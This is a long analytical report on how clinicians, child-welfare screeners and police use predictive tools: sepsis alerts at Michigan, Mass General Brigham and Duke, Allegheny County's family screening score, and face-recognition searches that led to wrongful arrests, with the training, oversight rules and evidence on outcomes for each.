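The new version beat the old one at all four sites, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. At Michigan, only about one alert in eight is correct, much as in 2021, but the model now catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases, up from 33. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites, where the thresholds are higher, so a nurse who changes hospitals has to relearn what a score means.

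The result looks worse in the last row of the table. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out people who developed sepsis before then. If those people are counted as missed, the model would have caught only about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases. Staff who do not know about this gap could take the lack of an early alert as reassurance.

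Timing is now a smaller problem. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, accuracy fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Their hospitals were already using the alerts, which may have influenced whom doctors tested and treated. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the model without showing clinicians its alerts. They did so for 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US.

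The researchers found an area under the curve of 0.89 using the definition of sepsis on which the hospitals had trained the model. This did not fall when they removed scores from after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they removed scores from after the first lactate test. They conclude that the model was not significantly less accurate before clinicians recognised sepsis, which seems too generous given the lactate result. Still, 0.75 is far better than the result for the first version, which Kamran and colleagues found performed about as well as chance.

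False alarms remain the main weakness. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21 per cent of visits at Mass General Brigham and caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases. Only 11 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

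In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the second version of its sepsis model and more than 100 organisations still using the first, so a clinician who reads about the improved model may be getting alerts from the old one.

### Duke's nurses on the phone

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own system, Sepsis Watch, and launched it in its emergency department in November 2018. Earlier automated alerts at Duke had tired staff out without helping patients. The team therefore decided to send the output to rapid response nurses, critical-care nurses who help with deteriorating patients around the hospital. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe how it worked:

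1. Every hour the model estimated each emergency patient's risk. A tablet showed the patients as coloured cards, with red for high risk and black for those who already met the criteria for sepsis.
2. For each red or black card, a rapid response nurse read the patient's chart and phoned the emergency doctor in charge.
3. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If so, the nurse followed up to make sure that colleagues completed the tests and treatments due within three and six hours.

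Nurses and doctors helped design the screens and the workflow over two years. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour and took this into account when setting the threshold. Like the council manager in the earlier example, they fitted the threshold to the staff available, but the nurses knew about it and helped decide it. The system ran silently for three months before launch, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold.

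The nurses had in-person training, in which they reviewed the signs and treatment of sepsis, practised on a test version of the system with invented patients and discussed who was responsible for what. The emergency doctors mostly heard about the system in staff meetings and by email. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors. The nurses trusted the system more. The training may have contributed, but the nurses also received figures on the programme's success, and the calls interrupted the doctors' work rather than the nurses'.

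Both groups said they did not know enough to judge whether the model was valid. Some nurses felt uneasy about phoning a doctor with so little information, so they waited for more to appear in the patient's record, which used up some of the time that early detection was supposed to gain. Some doctors worried about being sued if they dismissed a warning and the patient then developed sepsis. One nurse said she did not argue when a doctor disagreed with the system, because the doctor had seen the patient and she was looking at a screen.

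Sepsis Watch also had the timing problem that Kamran and colleagues found in Epic's model. Duke had included clinicians' actions among the inputs because this made the model more accurate. One doctor said he could bet money that an hour after he ordered blood cultures, he would get a call from Sepsis Watch. After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring nurses to call about a patient if a doctor had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

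### The work that made the system acceptable

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch for two years, according to PS News (2023). In *Repairing Innovation*, they argue that a new system breaks existing working relationships and that somebody has to repair them. At Duke, this repair work fell mainly to the nurses. Sepsis Watch required them to phone higher-ranking doctors they barely knew and suggest that a patient might have a condition the doctor had not diagnosed.

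The nurses worked out how to call doctors tactfully. They learned the doctors' schedules, avoided calling near the end of a shift and grouped several patients into one call. Some began by asking whether it was a good time, then mentioned a detail from the chart to show that they had read it. None of this was part of the model, and Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work. Elish also co-wrote Duke's own paper on the launch, so she was not a complete outsider, but Sandhu's interviews support much of this account.

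When doctors asked why Sepsis Watch had flagged a patient who did not look ill, the nurses could not tell them, because the system gave no reasons for its scores. Dina Sarro, a nurse who helped to introduce it, said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a WIRED article, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The hospital's clinical leaders had knowingly chosen accuracy over explanations, reasoning that sepsis has many causes but the treatment is much the same for all of them. That argument makes sense once a doctor has diagnosed sepsis, but it is less convincing when the doctor is still deciding whether the patient has it, because an explanation would show what to check.

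### A label for the model

Duke's developers also designed a one-page label for clinicians, modelled on those for food and medicines. They had built another model to predict which patients would die in hospital, so that staff could discuss the goals of care early. Someone then asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, explain the danger of such reuse with a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients did die less often, but only because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care might have denied it to them.

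The sepsis label covers what the model predicts, how it calculates the score, how well it performs locally and how to use it. It warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and letting it assign treatment automatically. The label has space for figures such as positive predictive value because the area under the curve, which researchers usually quote, doesn't help a clinician judge a particular alert.

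A label like this would have given the housing officer in the earlier example most of the information she lacked, but it would not have helped Sarro, whose colleagues wanted to know about one patient rather than the model in general. Sendak, Gao and colleagues presented the label as a draft that needed rigorous testing, and they did not show that clinicians who read it made better decisions.

### Whether patients do better

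*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Duke's model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community hospital group. The area under the curve was between 0.91 and 0.96, so the model can work well outside Duke, at least on past records. The test did not cover the phone calls, the training or the nurses' tact, which another hospital would have to develop for itself. Duke's own project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four people working full-time for a year, not counting the students who helped. Duke has licensed the model to a company, so other hospitals may get this home-built system as a vendor's product.

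Accurate prediction helps patients only if staff then treat them sooner or better. In their account of the launch, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues did not report whether the model had affected patients. They planned to compare care before and after the launch, mainly by whether patients received the recommended tests and treatments on time, with deaths as a secondary measure. Such a comparison cannot easily separate the model's effect from that of extra nurses, training and attention to sepsis.

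The evidence on Epic's model has a similar gap, because neither of the 2026 studies measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests the model improves outcomes. In it, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44 per cent after a hospital turned on alerts from the first version. Dutta and colleagues warn that the hospital identified cases from billing codes and that staff who are looking harder for sepsis will find more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no one's care improves. The evidence still lacks a controlled comparison, large enough to measure the effect on deaths, between similar patients treated with and without the current alerts.

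The research also contains little about patients, the decision recipients. Sandhu interviewed none, and an emergency patient may never learn that a model prompted the blood test or the antibiotics.

### What US vendors must tell clinicians

Duke wrote its label voluntarily, but federal rules have since required something similar from companies such as Epic. The US health department's office for health information technology published the rule, HTI-1, in January 2024, and the requirement took effect at the start of 2025. Developers who want federal certification for their electronic record systems must give users plain-language access to 31 "source attributes" for every predictive tool they supply with those systems. These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, uses to avoid, how the developer checked it for fairness and how well it performs.

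Under the rule, a developer may state that some items, including the results of outside testing, are not available. The rule does not require a hospital to show nurses and other staff the information or train them to use it, and it does not cover a tool that a hospital builds for itself, such as Duke's.

In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the source-attribute requirement as part of a wider deregulation programme. The requirement remains in force unless a final rule repeals it.

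Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions can be exempt from regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in its guidance that vendors who want this exemption describe the software's intended use, inputs, logic, testing and known limitations in plain language. In January 2026 the agency relaxed the guidance, for example by tolerating some software that offers only a single recommendation.

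Sepsis alerts fit the exemption badly. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device, and the 2026 version keeps the concern that clinicians in an emergency may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Before the launch, Duke worked with regulatory officials to make sure Sepsis Watch counted as decision support rather than a diagnostic device. Duke also told clinicians to weigh the output against other evidence. They could review the patient's chart but could not see why the model had turned a card red.

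## Allegheny County: hotline staff with a child-risk score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Its staff decide which reports to investigate. If they pass over the wrong one, a child may be badly hurt, and if they investigate needlessly, they send an official to the home of a family that has done nothing wrong. Since August 2016, a predictive model has helped them decide. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county calls the model the first of its kind in child welfare. Unlike Arkansas's nurses, who lost their say over hours of care, Allegheny's staff could overrule the model, and they rejected its strongest recommendation about four times in ten.

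### How a family gets its score

State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. Staff decide whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. Those other reports made up 11,751 of the 15,768 received in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A call screener takes down the caller's account, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends screening the report in (investigating it) or out (not investigating it). A supervisor then approves or changes the recommendation.

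The screener has to run the tool before the decision becomes final. The model uses more than 100 facts about each child and the adults around them. In the first version, the sources included records of past child-welfare reports, jail bookings and publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. The model scores every child in the household from 1 to 20, including children whom the caller did not describe as victims, but the screener sees only the highest score. In early 2017, about one report in ten got no score because the county had little information about the family beyond ages and addresses.

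The first version, in use until November 2018, predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the family again within two years if it did not. The county dropped the second prediction when it rebuilt the model. Screeners had not thought that families who scored high on it needed investigating, and hotline reports are the most racially uneven step in the process. The area under the curve for predicting removal was 0.70 at launch and 0.76 for the rebuilt model.

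A removal score of 18 or more made a report a "mandatory" screen-in, which meant the county would investigate unless a supervisor overrode the tool and recorded the reason. Since the rebuild, this default has applied to scores above 17 if one of the children is under 16. The screener then sees "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026). For families with low scores and no young children, the default is not to investigate, and the number is hidden too. In both cases the screener gets a recommendation but no score, and so cannot tell an 18 from a 20.

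### Three hours of training

Before the launch, screeners and managers attended a three-hour training session, as Cheng and Chouldechova report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022). Trainers explained how researchers had built the model and how well it predicted, showed staff how to produce and interpret a score, and worked through example cases. The county then hired a consultancy, Hornby Zeller Associates, to ask the screeners what they thought. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) contains the results.

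Two months after the launch, 16 of the 21 screeners answered a first survey, and 82 per cent of them felt somewhat or very well prepared. A few months later, 18 answered a second survey. All of them felt adequately prepared, and 17 said they understood what the score predicts. But 13 occasionally saw scores that seemed wrong given what they knew about the family, and two others saw such scores more often. Only half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately.

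The surveys recorded what screeners thought they understood, but nobody tested them, and there are reasons to doubt the 94 per cent. One member of the county's quality and analysis staff told Hornby Zeller Associates that the score is not about the current allegation, and that this "needs to be said often because people forget". Another pointed out that child-protection workers use "risk" to mean imminent danger of serious harm, whereas the model predicts events over the next two years. The county's own web page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the model predicts removal by a court.

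The difference matters because removal is partly the agency's own doing. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues that removal is reasonably independent of the agency, since a judge decides and everyone has a lawyer. But the judge sees only the cases that investigators bring, and a family that officials already watch closely may be more likely to lose a child than a less closely watched family that behaves the same way. A screener could sincerely agree that she understood what the score predicts while believing it measured danger to the child. Asking her to explain in her own words what a score of 16 means would have revealed more than asking whether she understood.

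Screeners who doubted a score mostly told a supervisor or checked the records themselves, and the county later added a button for reporting surprising scores. They had little chance to find out whether they or the score was right. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that, at least before the tool arrived, screeners almost never learned what happened to a family after they made their recommendation. Bainbridge thought people needed this kind of feedback to learn from experience.

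In other respects Allegheny's staff had far more support than the Arkansas nurses. A university team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the model, and the county published the method. The county spent about $1.2 million on development, a third of it on outside evaluations. Screeners asked for the rebuilt model to take the current allegation into account. Managers had wanted screeners to weigh the allegation themselves, but they agreed because the change made staff more confident in the score. Screeners then needed to know that the score included the allegation, so that they didn't count it twice.

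Training also did not help when staff ran out of time. In late 2017, with colleagues on leave and calls increasing, screeners began sorting reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the tool. A week or two later, some of the reports in the "probably not serious" group turned out to have high scores. Front-line managers had not told anyone about the sorting, and the county had no monitoring that would have caught the problem. The county later gave the staff extra help and began to track how long each report waited for a score.

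### How often staff overruled the tool

Staff investigated 41 per cent of the reports they had a choice about while the first version was in use. The rate rose with the score, but nowhere near as steeply as it would have if staff had simply followed the tool:

| Score category | Reports that staff investigated | Investigations that led to an open case |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 23% | 29% |
| Low | 31% | 35% |
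| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| "Mandatory" | 61% | 45% |

The county explains the overrides by saying that many of the "mandatory" cases involved older children with long agency histories. What the callers described in these cases did not seem like abuse or neglect to the screeners. The county defends these children's high scores with hospital data, which show that 0.65 per cent of children who scored 20 went to hospital for self-inflicted injuries, compared with 0.03 per cent of those who scored 1.

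The model's score and the supervisor's override could both be right. The model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within the next two years, while the supervisor had to decide whether this report justified sending an investigator. A teenager may be in real danger of hurting himself even though his parents have done nothing that calls for an investigation, and the county has suggested that such families need a different kind of help. The overrides are therefore weak evidence that supervisors distrust automation.

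The last column is a rough check on the screeners' judgement, because the investigators who decided whether to open a case could not see the score. They opened cases for 35 per cent of the low-scoring families they visited, not far below the 45 per cent for "mandatory" families. Screeners who sent an investigator despite a low score had apparently often noticed something the score did not reflect. But the column covers only families whom staff chose to investigate, so it does not measure how many of the others needed help.

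### When the scores were wrong

A software fault provided an unplanned test of the screeners. Until February 2019, the live system often entered zero for facts that it should have counted, so many families got the wrong score. Most of the errors lowered the score, and the average was about one point too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records in the county's databases.

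De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the episode in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, screeners' decisions moved closer to the score after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong.

The follow-up by Cheng and Chouldechova used 14,475 reports and compared those with the same displayed score and similar allegations and families. When the displayed score was too low, staff investigated 12 percentage points more often than when it was correct, about the same difference as an 11-point change in the score otherwise made. When the score was too high, they investigated only about 4 percentage points less often.

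This is good evidence that the screeners had other information and used it, but it does not prove that anyone noticed a wrong score. Three screeners in the second survey said they had made up their minds before they ran the tool. The score is unlikely to mislead a screener who works that way, but it won't help them either. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable data on which children had been maltreated, so they could not tell whether the screeners made good decisions when they departed from the score.

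The fault was also relatively easy to work around. If the model had counted none of a family's earlier reports, the screener could still see them in the file. She would have no such clue if the model worked as designed but gave old reports too much weight, because the file and the score would agree.

Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may have corrected less for scores that were too high because they were more afraid of leaving a child in danger than of investigating unnecessarily. They add that an overestimate may also be harder to spot. Whatever the cause, the screener's judgement protected families with wrongly high scores much less than children with wrongly low ones.

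Senior screeners were not clearly better than juniors at making up for wrong scores. The study included 11 seniors, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, 16 juniors who had started later, and 49 temporary workers. The juniors followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point on the scale raised their chance of recommending an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the seniors, who recommended investigation more often overall. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the seniors in making up for wrong scores.

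Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies to preserve what experienced staff know, since people who join later never learn to do the job without a score. Agencies could have new screeners judge some old reports before they see the scores, then compare their reasoning with a senior colleague's.

### Why studies of race disagree

About 13 per cent of the county's residents are Black, but around half of hotline reports involve a Black child. The model does not use race, but the county acknowledges that it uses facts correlated with race, such as criminal records. Up to the end of 2017, 47 per cent of Black children had scores of 15 or more, compared with 39 per cent of white children.

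Several teams have studied how the tool affected this gap, using different comparisons. A Stanford team evaluated the first version for the county in 2019 and studied a later version in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, a different group from Cheng and Chouldechova, published *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* in 2022.

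| Study | What it compared | What happened to the racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| County's 2019 evaluation | Decisions before and after the first version | Narrowed for opened cases |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Decisions before any tool and with a later version | Generally narrowed in the short term, mixed results over six months |
| Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues | Staff using the tool and the model acting alone | Smaller when staff decided |
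| Cheng and Chouldechova | Black and white families with the same score and similar reports | No clear gap in investigations |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | The gap before and after the tool | Fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9 |

Most of these results can be true together. If staff had obeyed the model, they might have investigated Black families at a much higher rate than white ones. By using their own judgement, they could have reduced that gap, and the remaining gap could also have been smaller than the one before the tool existed. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison with the model alone as purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. That seems too quick, since a county considering whether to make the defaults harder to override, as Allegheny was in 2019, needs to know what would happen if staff had less say.

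Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues credit the workers, but Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the default for high scores, since the gap in investigations shrank most among the highest-scoring reports, by 6 percentage points or about two thirds. The overall gap dropped sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then partly returned, but the improvement among high-scoring families lasted.

The 2019 evaluation found that the racial gap narrowed as the county opened more cases for white children and investigated Black children at a slightly lower rate. Rittenhouse and colleagues likewise think the tool mainly added high-risk white families whom staff would once have passed over. If investigations protect children, this is an improvement for everyone. But a parent who regards an investigation as an intrusion would say that the county became fairer partly by intruding on more white families.

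Some of the evidence favours the first view. Staff sometimes close a report without an investigation, and a child then enters foster care within six months. After the tool arrived, the share of reports with this outcome fell by 22 per cent for white families and 11 per cent for Black families. However, more investigations of the highest-scoring families ended without a removal. The study treats removal as a sign of severe maltreatment, so any bias in which families lose a child also affects its measure of success.

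Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear racial gap partly because they adjusted for the type of allegation, the number of children and other features of each report. This adjustment is reasonable for testing whether a screener treats two similar reports differently, but it leaves out any unfairness in who gets reported and for what, which is much of what critics object to. The researchers acknowledge that historical bias in the records could lead them to underestimate the effect of race.

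Many critics would not be satisfied by a smaller gap anyway. Haim and Vaithianathan note in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026) that critics such as Virginia Eubanks and Emily Keddell regard such models as an extension of surveillance or as a technical fix for deeper problems. For example, the first Allegheny model used records of publicly funded treatment, so it had data on a parent who went to a public clinic for depression but not on one who saw a private therapist. The rebuilt model dropped most of these records and all the data on welfare benefits, though for the technical reason that the data had changed over time.

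Haim and Vaithianathan describe a 2024 study by Eiermann of 121 US counties, some of which used predictive models after deciding to investigate. Racial gaps shrank in the counties that used the models, but interventions in poor families may have increased.

None of the before-and-after studies can fully separate the tool's effects from those of other changes. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge this about their own results, which cover the pandemic and several policy changes. Rittenhouse and colleagues partly addressed the problem by using abuse reports that the county must always investigate as a comparison group. They estimated that the tool roughly halved the racial gap in removals, but the result was only weakly significant. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and have interests in a company that does this kind of work, which is a reason to want an independent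 replication.

### Two tests elsewhere

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties. Grimon and Mills ran one in Colorado, giving child-protection staff access to a similar score for some reports but not others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. It also narrowed racial gaps in contact with the agency, especially among low-risk children, though only 4 per cent of children in the agency's caseload were Black.

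The trial's most useful finding for training is that the score seems to have helped by freeing staff to concentrate on other important parts of the allegation. If so, a screener gains most from the tool when she lets it summarise the family's history and spends the time she saves on what the caller has said. An employer who measured success by how often she agreed with the score would miss this benefit and might discourage it.

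Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar model in December 2021. There, teams of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers meet for an hour to discuss up to four reports. Because of a technical limitation, only the morning teams could see the score. They were free to ignore it, since the county set no default decision for any score.

The researchers conclude that teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of them to a gentler form of assessment. Teams did not investigate more high-risk families, and the effects faded over time even though supervisors consulted the tool more often. Supervisors may have learned from the tool, or they may have looked at the score and then done what they would have done anyway.

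These results are less solid than the Colorado trial's. Morning teams investigated 48 per cent of reports and afternoon teams 37 per cent, although the average score was the same, so the sessions evidently differed in more than access to the tool. The researchers say they compared the two sessions before and after the launch, but later acknowledge that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. The effect on low-risk families was only marginally significant once they allowed for other differences.

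The score appeared with a colour, from green to red, and teams investigated more often when a family's risk was just high enough to turn the colour from orange to red. The county had never told staff what to do about a red score, but they seem to have treated the colour as an instruction, much as the charge nurse in Nevada treated a sepsis alert.

### What families learn about the score

When Allegheny County decides to investigate, a caseworker visits the family, talks to teachers and relatives, and has up to 60 days to reach a conclusion. She can discuss the caller's allegations with the parents, but she cannot tell them their score or whether the default for high scores led to her visit, because only the screener and the supervisor can see the score. The parents' lawyer cannot see it either, nor can the judge if the case goes to court. The county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* discusses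 stigma, race and cost at length but does not mention telling families that they have a score.

The county has good reasons for keeping the score from investigators. A caseworker who knew that a family had scored 20 might expect to find abuse and see an untidy kitchen as evidence of it. Without the score, she has to judge the family on what she finds, and the county has to persuade a court with that evidence. Secrecy also makes it possible to test the tool, since an investigator who knew the score might open a case because of it, which would make the model appear to have been right.

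These reasons apply much less to the family. The county could tell parents about their score after the investigation, when it could no longer influence the caseworker. Some risk of stigma would remain, for example if the score came up later in a custody dispute. But the stigma would hurt the parents themselves, and many would probably prefer to know.

Disclosure would also help correct mistakes. The software fault lasted more than two years, and staff compensated for it least when a score was too high. Parents have good reason to look for that kind of error. A mother would need to see the information behind the score, as well as the number, to notice and report that the model had confused her records with someone else's or missed a fact in her favour.

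In Arkansas, the law let people demand reasons because the state was taking away a benefit they already had. A child-welfare investigation takes nothing away at first, and by the time a court considers removing a child, the score is officially no longer part of the case. But the score may have helped decide whether the family was investigated, and parents have no opportunity to challenge that decision.

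The county has had doubts about limiting who sees the score. In 2019 it said that too many high-risk cases were still not getting services or the right priority after screening, and it planned to explore whether managers and supervisors of investigations should see the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues still describe the score as confined to screening. If the county extended access, investigators would no longer be judging families without knowing the score, and the county would lose its best argument for keeping the score from parents.

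## Police officers who act on face-recognition matches

Detectives with a picture of an unknown thief can use face-recognition software to suggest names. The software compares the picture with a database of photographs, often mugshots and driving-licence photos, and lists the people who look most similar. Until they have a name, the detectives have no file to check, whereas a hotline screener in Allegheny County can compare a score with the family's file. The list should only tell police whom to investigate, but US officers have repeatedly arrested people on little else. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit that the civil-liberties group filed in June for a wrongly arrested man, counts 15 publicly known cases.

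### From a camera image to an arrest

Systems differ, but a search that ends in an arrest typically goes like this:

1. An officer chooses a still image of the suspect, called the probe, often from a security camera.
2. The software turns the face into a numerical template and compares it with the template of every photo in the database. Each comparison produces a similarity score.
3. The software lists the highest-scoring people as candidates. There may be dozens or even hundreds.
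4. An examiner looks at the candidates beside the probe and decides whether any of them could be the same person.
5. A detective receives the examiner's choice as a lead and should then look for other evidence, such as phone records or an alibi.
6. The detective may put the candidate's photo in a line-up with "fillers", photos of people known to be innocent, and show it to a witness.
7. If the witness picks the candidate, the detective asks a judge for an arrest warrant.

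Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, says nobody properly carried out the fifth step in his case. In 2024, police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. An investigator at the Jacksonville sheriff's office searched with a grainy image and told the officer in charge that it was a "93% match" to Dillon, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

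The suspect was supposedly a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. His complaint says the officer left this out of the warrant application, along with number-plate records suggesting that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the area. The witness who picked him from a line-up had not seen the crime. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

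### What a 93 per cent match means

A similarity score measures how close two face templates are, on a scale that the software's designers chose, such as a percentage or a number up to 1,000. The score does not account for how many other people in the database resemble the suspect, or whether the suspect is in it. If the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, however high the score.

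Suppose a database contains one million photos and the software's false-match rate is 1 in 100,000, meaning that photos of two different people score above the threshold once in 100,000 comparisons. A search will produce about ten false candidates (1,000,000 ÷ 100,000), even if the suspect isn't in the database. If he is and the software finds him, there will be about 11 candidates, and without other evidence each has about a 9 per cent chance of being the right one. If the suspect is as likely to be missing from the database as in it, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

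This is the same problem of low positive predictive value as with the sepsis alerts, and it gets worse as the database grows. Florida's shared police system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, which at the same false-match rate would produce about 385 false matches per search. A stricter threshold, with a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million, would reduce false matches in the smaller database to about one for every ten searches. It would also miss more culprits, especially when the probe image is blurred. An officer who sees only "93%" cannot work out how many false matches to expect or how likely the search is to miss the culprit.

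According to the complaint, a precise-looking percentage encourages automation bias, but experiments support this only in part. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 members of the public a probe image of a culprit and three innocent candidates, with scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. Participants thought the candidate with the score of 98 looked most like the culprit, but they were no more likely to identify him as the culprit.

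False information about criminal history had a stronger effect. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka described one randomly chosen candidate as having past convictions for similar crimes. Of the people who identified anyone, 51 per cent chose him, compared with 26 and 23 per cent for the other two.

The Italian police system always lists 50 candidates with similarity percentages, according to *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (2026) by Naser, Tessitore and colleagues. They tested a copy of the system on 180 untrained people and found that showing the percentages made no significant overall difference to accuracy. But when the right face was missing from the list, people still picked someone 28 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the layout. In Stewart and Kukucka's first task, 74 per cent of participants picked an innocent man. Hiding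 the scores may therefore help less than hiding criminal records and reminding examiners that the suspect may not be on the list.

### Why a line-up may only repeat the mistake

A line-up is a good test when the suspect is in it for some reason other than his face, such as a fingerprint. If he is innocent, he should look no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so a witness is unlikely to pick him by mistake. Face-recognition software chooses a candidate because he looks like the culprit. The detective then chooses fillers who resemble the candidate, but they will usually look less like the culprit than he does. An honest witness is therefore most likely to pick the candidate, even if he is innocent.

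An invented example shows how much resemblance can weaken line-up evidence. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time, so that being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the witness would pick an innocent look-alike 50 per cent of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2. For a suspect with about a 9 per cent chance of guilt before the line-up, being picked raises that chance to about 38 per cent in the ordinary case and about 11 per cent in the look-alike case.

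When a witness picks the software's match from a photo line-up, detectives have treated the choice as a second, independent identification. In more than half of the 15 known cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. A witness may remember the culprit's height or build and reject everyone, so the ACLU of Florida slightly overstates the problem when it says that the witness's choice merely repeats the software's.

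### Robert Williams and Detroit's new rules

After a theft from a watch shop in 2018, a face-recognition search in Detroit wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving-licence photo, as White reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, then held him for 30 hours in an overcrowded, dirty cell. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on a false face-recognition match. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained officers on the dangers of misusing it.

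The city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to new rules, which a federal court can enforce until June 2028. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) sets them out in detail:

- Officers may request a search only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. Shoplifting does not qualify.
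- An examiner must record the quality of the probe and refuse an unsuitable one. A second examiner and a supervisor have to agree with any lead.
- Before holding a photo line-up, detectives need independent evidence against the suspect. They may not use the photo that the software found. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect.
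- A lead combined with a line-up is not enough for an arrest. The detective needs further reliable evidence and written approval from two commanding officers.

Detroit also had a year to train the detectives, investigators and supervisors in precinct units that use face recognition. Trained examiners had to teach them how a search works, which photos are in each database, and how lighting, angle and image quality affect accuracy. The course had to cover studies showing that the technology is less accurate on people with darker skin. Officers across the department receive training on the rules every year, but the settlement does not require anyone to be tested on what they have learned.

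The rules probably protect people more than the training does, because a detective who has forgotten the training on image quality still has to find more evidence and persuade two commanders. The settlement also required the department to audit arrests since 2017 that followed a face-recognition search, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

### More arrests in 2025 and 2026

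Detroit's rules do not bind other cities. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in Orlando wrongly arrested Beau Burgess that August. Jalil Richardson, from North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. His case involved the same sheriff's office that had run the search for Dillon.

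In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud, although she says she had never been there. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had supplied the lead after running the suspects' fake IDs through their own face-recognition software (Ratanpal, 2026). Lipps spent more than five months in custody.

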